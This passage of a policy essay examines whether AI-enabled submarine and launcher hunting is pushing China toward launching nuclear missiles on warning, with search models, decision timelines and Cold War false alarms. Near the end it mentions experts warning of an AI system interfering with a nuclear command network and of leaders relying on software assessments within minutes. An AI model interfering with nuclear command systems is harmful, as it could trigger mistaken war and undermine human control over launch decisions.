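AI could also steer underwater drones that follow submarines, but Stefanick estimates that covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. A drone without a nuclear reactor can't follow a submarine for a whole patrol, so it has to hand over to another one nearby. The estimate assumes that drones can signal to each other over 10 kilometres. Better autonomy would not reduce the number needed, because it depends on how far the drones can communicate without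 being detected.

### China's noisier submarines

Sanchez concludes only that missile submarines that are survivable today will stay so, and China's may not be survivable now. According to *The Maritime Leg of China's Naval Deterrent is Coming of Age* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, China's six Type 094 missile submarines are too noisy to reliably pass undetected through chokepoints such as the Bashi Channel, south of Taiwan. Analysts therefore expect them to stay in a "bastion", an area near home that ships, aircraft and other submarines protect.

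Public estimates of how noisy China's missile submarines are are old and inconsistent. One Chinese source from the early 2000s gave 120 decibels for the Type 094. If that figure is comparable with the estimate for the Ohio class, an enemy could hear a Type 094 from roughly 3 to 30 times as far away as an Ohio. Later versions are probably quieter. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough for the US Navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun.

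Stefanick's model of such a search supports Fanell. In the model, ten American attack submarines look for five Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. Each hunter moves at 10 kilometres an hour, detects everything within 10 kilometres and never has a false positive. The hunters also know which fifth of the area each target is in, and nobody interferes with them. If the targets stayed still, the search would take 63 days. Because they can move into water that a hunter has already checked, it takes about 180 days to reach a 95 percent chance of finding any given target. As with mobile launchers, the chance of finding all of them is lower, at 77 percent after 180 days and only about 10 percent after 60.

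The result depends heavily on how many submarines China has at sea. If there were only one, and all ten hunters searched its 600,000-square-kilometre area, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding it within just over five weeks. Submarines in port are much easier targets because satellites can see them.

An attacker would do better to follow each submarine from the moment it leaves port, as the United States did in the Cold War. China's geography makes this easier. The Strategist's *Why the US will stay dominant in undersea warfare* points out that submarines from the main base, on Hainan, have to cross fairly shallow water before they reach the deep sea. But passive sonar gives only the direction of a sound, so the follower has to manoeuvre to work out the distance, and it needs to be faster and quieter than its target to do this reliably. The United States also had only 50 attack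 submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985, and in a war over Taiwan it would need them to sink ships and protect aircraft carriers.

China can also search for the American submarines that hunt its missile submarines. In its own waters it has little need to hide, so it can use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and detects the echoes. A Chinese missile submarine can also deliberately lead a pursuer past seabed sensors. If those sensors are twice as likely to detect the American submarine in any given hour as that submarine is to detect its target, China has a two-in-three chance of detecting the other side first.

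On 6 July 2026 China fired a missile with a dummy warhead from a submarine into the South Pacific. In *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement*, Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026) put the distance at about 7,300 kilometres and call the test China's first launch of a submarine-launched missile into open international waters. The state news agency Xinhua's report, *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026), did not name the missile.

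RUSI says observers widely assume that the missile China tested was the new JL-3, but the evidence favours the older JL-2. Both analysts in Naval News' *China's Pacific SLBM Test Signals Shift Toward Continuous At-Sea Deterrence* (2026) think a JL-2 more likely, and the distance it flew roughly matches the JL-2's maximum range. Liang (2026), in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*, reports that a senior Taiwanese intelligence official also identified it as a JL-2 and said the submarine was on the surface when it fired. The test is good evidence that the missile works over its full range, but it is no evidence that the submarine can hide, especially if it fired from the surface.

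The JL-3 missile matters more for survivability than the test. Liang says China deployed it in 2022 and that its likely range of 10,000 kilometres covers most of the continental United States from Chinese coastal waters. A submarine carrying it has much less need to pass through the chokepoints where its noise would reveal it. China is also developing a quieter submarine, the Type 096, but in July Naval News found no sign that China had launched one.

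China's missile submarines are therefore less secure than American ones, but still hard to hunt down. They are most exposed in port and on their way out to sea, and an enemy that lost track of them would probably need months to find them all again.

### The case for transparent oceans

Some researchers expect much bigger changes than Sanchez and Stefanick do. A team at the Australian National University concluded in 2020 that the oceans are likely (a probability of 75 percent) to be transparent by the 2050s. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (Williams 2020) describes how the team broke the question into smaller ones, judged how far the evidence on each could be trusted, and combined the answers using a method called subjective logic. Elizabeth Williams, a member of the team, calls the model "inherently subjective", so the figure is best read as organised expert opinion.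 The engineer David Stupples, writing in Asia Times, expects AI to combine data from many sensors and predict where submarines will go, and thinks the oceans may become transparent as early as the 2030s.

The main evidence that such a system is on its way comes from China. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (2025), Tye Graham and Peter Singer describe a five-layer network, running from the seabed to space, that would track American and allied submarines. Michael Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a US congressional commission, lists the layers:

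- seabed observatories and hydrophone arrays, connected by cables;
- buoys that relay data by satellite, mobile network or sound;
- ships and aircraft;
- ocean-watching satellites;
- AI that combines all the data, which Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain".

Horowitz takes the programme seriously as a threat to American undersea superiority, but reports that it is still in research and prototyping. He doubts that AI will make the oceans transparent, because communicating underwater is so difficult. Sensors are of little use to a central AI if they can't send it data quickly, and cables and buoys are easiest to maintain and defend near one's own coast.

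American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, most of it far from any Chinese cable. American attack submarines, however, would have to enter the South China Sea to hunt China's missile submarines. So the first effect of a working network would probably be to make China's own second-strike force safer.

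## Is fear of a disarming strike moving China toward launch on warning?

An attacker would struggle to destroy all of China's mobile launchers and submarines at once. But China has also built 320 missile silos, which anyone with satellite images can find, and the Pentagon thinks China is preparing to launch the missiles in them on warning of an attack.

### What the Pentagon reports

Most of the public evidence comes from *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, which the Pentagon sends to Congress every year. The 2021 edition said that China's military "is implementing" a launch-on-warning posture, which Chinese texts call "early warning counterstrike". It added that China "probably seeks to keep at least a portion of its force" in this posture and had practised it since 2017. China had at least one early warning satellite and almost certainly still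 stored most of its warheads apart from their missiles.

The 2022 edition kept nearly the same wording but said the new silo units were the most likely to launch on warning. It also raised the estimates to three satellites and more than 400 warheads. By 2024 the Pentagon counted more than 600 warheads and 320 new silos, according to Erickson's summary, *Department of Defense Just Released 2024 China Military Power Report* (2024). 19FortyFive, a defence news site, reports that China fired two missiles from training silos in September 2023. A blog post, *CMPR 2024 thoughts* (2024), infers that American intelligence saw this as launch-on-warning practice, but concedes that outsiders can't know what China was testing.

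The December 2025 edition, from what is now the Department of War, uses more cautious wording. China "probably made progress on its attempts to achieve" the capability in 2024, and will likely keep refining it for the rest of the decade. An attempt to achieve a capability is less than a posture that China "is implementing". The details, however, are more specific than before:

- China's satellites can "reportedly" detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. China probably added two such satellites in 2024 and early 2025.
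- Large ground radars can "probably" confirm the alert.
- China has "likely" loaded more than 100 of the new silos with missiles, which are "very likely" meant for early warning counterstrike.
- In December 2024 China fired several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre.

The December launches are good evidence that crews can fire quickly once they have an order, but much weaker evidence that sensors, commanders and political leaders can detect an attack and give the order in time. The Pentagon also reports that corruption left some silos with malfunctioning lids, a serious defect when missiles have to launch within minutes.

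Much of the data in the Pentagon's 2025 edition stops in late 2024 or early 2025, according to War on the Rocks, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), published in July, estimates that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. That is close to the Pentagon's figure for 2024, so growth may have slowed, although the two estimates may not count the same things. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

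### China's promise not to go first

China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time nor under any circumstances". In response to the 2021 edition, the state-run newspaper Global Times (2021) quoted experts who repeated this promise and contrasted it with American policy. China has also urged other countries to give up launch on warning.

The Pentagon thinks Beijing sees no contradiction between launch on warning and its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because the launch would answer an attack that had already begun. That is reasonable if the warning is correct, but if China launched on a false warning, it would have used nuclear weapons first while believing that it was keeping its promise.

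### Why fire before the warheads land

If an attacker aims two accurate warheads at each silo, about one silo in a hundred survives. With a hundred loaded silos, China would have about one missile left after such an attack, but it could fire all hundred if it launched before the warheads arrived. Even a 50 percent chance of China launching in time means the attacker would face about 50 missiles on average.

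American missile defence makes the difference larger. If one Chinese missile with a single warhead survived, the United States could fire several of its 44 interceptors at it and would almost certainly stop it. If a hundred such missiles survived, all 44 interceptors would stop about 24 of them, at a success rate of 55 percent.

The time China has to respond depends on where the attack comes from. A missile from the American mainland takes about 30 minutes to arrive. For one launched from a submarine close to the coast, 14 minutes is a reasonable estimate, though it might take somewhat longer to reach the new silos, which are far inland. In the table, the alert takes four minutes, and sending the order, firing the missiles and getting them clear is assumed to take another six.

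| Minutes | From the American mainland | From a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 14 |
| Alert reaches the command centre | 4 | 4 |
| Order, firing and getting clear (assumed) | 6 | 6 |
| Left to check the alarm and decide | 20 | 4 |

Much of the twenty minutes passes before radar can detect the warhead. A warhead that covers 10,000 kilometres in 30 minutes travels about 333 kilometres a minute, so if a radar first detects it 3,000 kilometres from its target, only nine minutes remain. Firing takes six of those, which leaves three minutes to decide with both kinds of sensor in agreement. A radar that faces the right way can detect a missile from a nearby submarine much sooner after launch, but then there are only about four minutes for the whole decision.

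According to Cunningham (2023), in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*, China's rules require members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership, and of the Central Military Commission to agree before the country launches nuclear weapons or even puts them on alert. They could hardly meet and agree in four minutes. To launch in time against a submarine attack, they would have to be together already or have given someone else the authority in advance.

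Launch on warning works much better against land-based missiles than against missiles launched from submarines, so an attacker planning a disarming strike would have good reason to start with the submarine-launched missiles. It also works poorly against stealth bombers and cruise missiles, which lack the large rocket flame that infrared satellites detect.

### Is AI the reason?

The best evidence that AI is adding to China's fears is a *New York Times* review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, summarised in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chinese military researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing thinks AI makes it much harder for its missiles to survive.

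Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing predict that AI could cut the time the United States takes to make a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". The Pentagon's separate 90-second figure refers to how quickly Chinese satellites can detect a launch. Faster American decisions would not shorten a missile's flight, so China would have just as long to respond once its satellites detected the launch. Faster decisions would matter more for China's mobile launchers, because the United States could fire sooner after finding one.

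The studies show what military researchers worry about, but researchers don't set nuclear policy, and some may stress a threat to win support for their own projects. Timing is a stronger reason to doubt that AI is the cause. Recent advances in AI may be strengthening China's interest in launch on warning, but they cannot have started it. The Pentagon reports that China considered launching its silo-based missiles on warning in the 1970s and 1980s, but its radar was apparently unreliable. Chinese forces were practising the current form of launch on warning by 2017, and China was building silos in large numbers by 2021.

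AI also has no direct bearing on the silos, because an attacker already knows where they are. Any link to AI has to be indirect. If China can no longer trust its mobile launchers and submarines to stay hidden, it has to rely more on its silo-based missiles, which are much more useful if they can be launched before they are hit. This is plausible, but other American weapons could have the same effect.

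Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, studied Chinese-language debates and found that strategists increasingly believe American non-nuclear weapons threaten China's nuclear forces, and increasingly fear that the United States would use a few low-yield nuclear weapons in a war. They conclude that China is changing its forces to make sure it can retaliate, but they find only limited evidence that its underlying strategy has changed. Two think tanks, CEPA and Defense Priorities, also point to American policy. CEPA says American decisions, such as missile defence plans, are the key driver of China's posture. Defense Priorities cites missile defence and tactical nuclear weapons, and finds it surprising that China did not expand its nuclear forces sooner.

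All of this supports the idea that fear of being disarmed pushes states towards launch on warning. It also suggests that AI is one cause among several, and probably not the largest so far. Missile defence also adds to the fear of a disarming strike, because it reduces the number of missiles an attacker has to destroy.

Politics is a more serious rival explanation. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the build-up also results from major shifts in how China's leaders make decisions, which foreign analysts do not yet understand well, so his *Political drivers of China's nuclear buildup* (2024) covers domestic factors as well as foreign threats. The Pentagon suggests that Beijing probably also wants its nuclear weapons to discourage the United States from joining a conventional war, such as one over Taiwan. In 2021 the Pentagon also judged that China's forces seemed likely to grow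 faster than any enemy's ability to threaten them, which is more growth than fear of a disarming strike would require.

These motives explain the number of warheads better than they explain launch on warning. A government that wants a large arsenal for status has little need to drill crews to fire within minutes. Imitation may play some part, since Chinese military textbooks recommend an alert posture comparable to those of the United States and Russia. The warning satellites are weaker evidence than the drills because they have other uses. Saunders (2021) told a congressional commission that China's new warning systems would also support missile defence and give leaders a clearer picture in a crisis.

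Cunningham says outsiders do not know why China is expanding its arsenal so quickly, which fairly describes the evidence on motives. There is much stronger support for the narrower claim that China's early warning counterstrike posture is partly a response to fear for its silos, because the posture's main function is to protect the missiles in them.

### Fear without the means

Advances in publicly available AI can make Beijing more afraid of a disarming strike even if American targeting hardly improves. This is because Chinese analysts cannot inspect secret American software, and Washington has no convincing way to show that a search for China's nuclear forces would fail.

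But China's history suggests that fear of a disarming strike is not enough to move it to launch on warning. In Wu's models, Chinese retaliation was doubtful as far back as 1984, yet China relied on riding out an attack. It had some interest in launch on warning during the 1980s, but no reliable way to do it. Since then it has acquired warning satellites, better radars and hundreds of silos for solid-fuel missiles, which need no fuelling before launch. Fear probably made China want these systems more, but China also needed the money and technology to acquire them.

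### Four false alarms

The last premise is that launch on warning makes a mistaken nuclear war more likely. Several alarms during the Cold War and its aftermath could have led to such a war.

On 9 November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip generated false counts of incoming missiles. In both cases, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack.

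On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles because its sensors registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice never reached the operators. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and ended when the rocket was found not to be heading for Russia.

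Four alarms without a launch show that people can catch such errors, but they are weak evidence that the risk is small. Even if each alarm had carried a one-in-five chance of a launch, there would have been about a 41 percent chance that none of the four led to one.

China's satellites and radars together should catch an error like the one in 1983, if its leaders wait for the radars. Waiting would use up most of the time they had to respond to a missile attack from the American mainland. An error like the one in 1995 would be harder to catch, because a real rocket was in the air and better sensors would have confirmed the launch.

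It also helped Petrov that no war was under way. In a war over Taiwan, the same alarm would be much easier to believe. The United States might attack Chinese radars or communications for conventional reasons, and Acton (2018) warns that the victim could mistake such an attack for the start of a strike on its nuclear forces. China's leaders would then have to judge an ambiguous alarm without some of their sensors.

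AI might help to check alarms quickly. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military states that the military wants AI to process reconnaissance data and support command decisions. But engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train such software on, so they would have to rely on simulations and missile tests. China has affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but human control would not help much if the person deciding had four minutes and no information except the software's assessment.

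Some people reply that good warning makes war less likely, because leaders who can't see an attack coming may act on rumours or feel they have to strike before they lose their weapons. With satellites, they can check that no missiles have left American silos. This is a strong argument for having the satellites but a much weaker one for launching on their warnings, since a government can watch for an attack and still wait for the first explosion before retaliating. China also has little to gain from striking first, because it could not destroy the American submarines at sea.

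### Other ways to keep a deterrent

Building a larger force is the most obvious alternative to launch on warning. The Australian Department of Defence's *Pentagon's China Military Power Report* (2021) points out that more silos and mobile launchers would help some missiles survive by giving an attacker more targets. If the United States could not tell which of China's 320 silos were loaded, it would have to attack all of them. At two warheads per silo, this would take 640 warheads, over a third of the roughly 1,800 it has deployed. The silos may therefore be useful to China even if it never launches on warning.

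The weakness of this approach is that very few of the silo-based missiles would survive. If one silo in a hundred survived, even 320 loaded silos would leave only about three missiles. China would have to rely on its mobile launchers and submarines for most of its retaliation. The United States might also respond to a larger Chinese force by enlarging its own.

China could also use its warning system to move launchers instead of firing missiles. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within about 2.9 kilometres, which a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers in a little over four minutes. Even if a warhead aimed at the garrison arrived in 14 minutes and the alert took four minutes to reach the crew, they could escape by leaving within five minutes of the alert. If the alarm turned out to be false, the crew could drive back. But crews would have to stay ready to leave at any moment,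 and the United States might see launchers rushing out as preparation for an attack.

China and the United States could address the causes of this fear by agreeing on limits, but they are far from doing so. China suspended their arms control talks in April 2024. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) reports that Chinese officials increasingly insist on stabilising the political relationship before discussing nuclear issues. Limits on missile defence would meet one of China's main concerns, but the United States is planning to expand its defences. Limits on AI targeting would be even harder to agree, because neither side could easily check the other's software.

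Crisis measures are more realistic. In September 2026, experts in a US–China dialogue urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Leaders might then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

A standing agreement to announce missile tests would reduce the risk of another false alarm like the one in 1995, as long as the notices reached the radar crews. China already has such an agreement with Russia, and it told the United States in advance about its September 2024 test over the Pacific. But the Pentagon reports that Beijing has shown "no appetite" for a regular arrangement with Washington.
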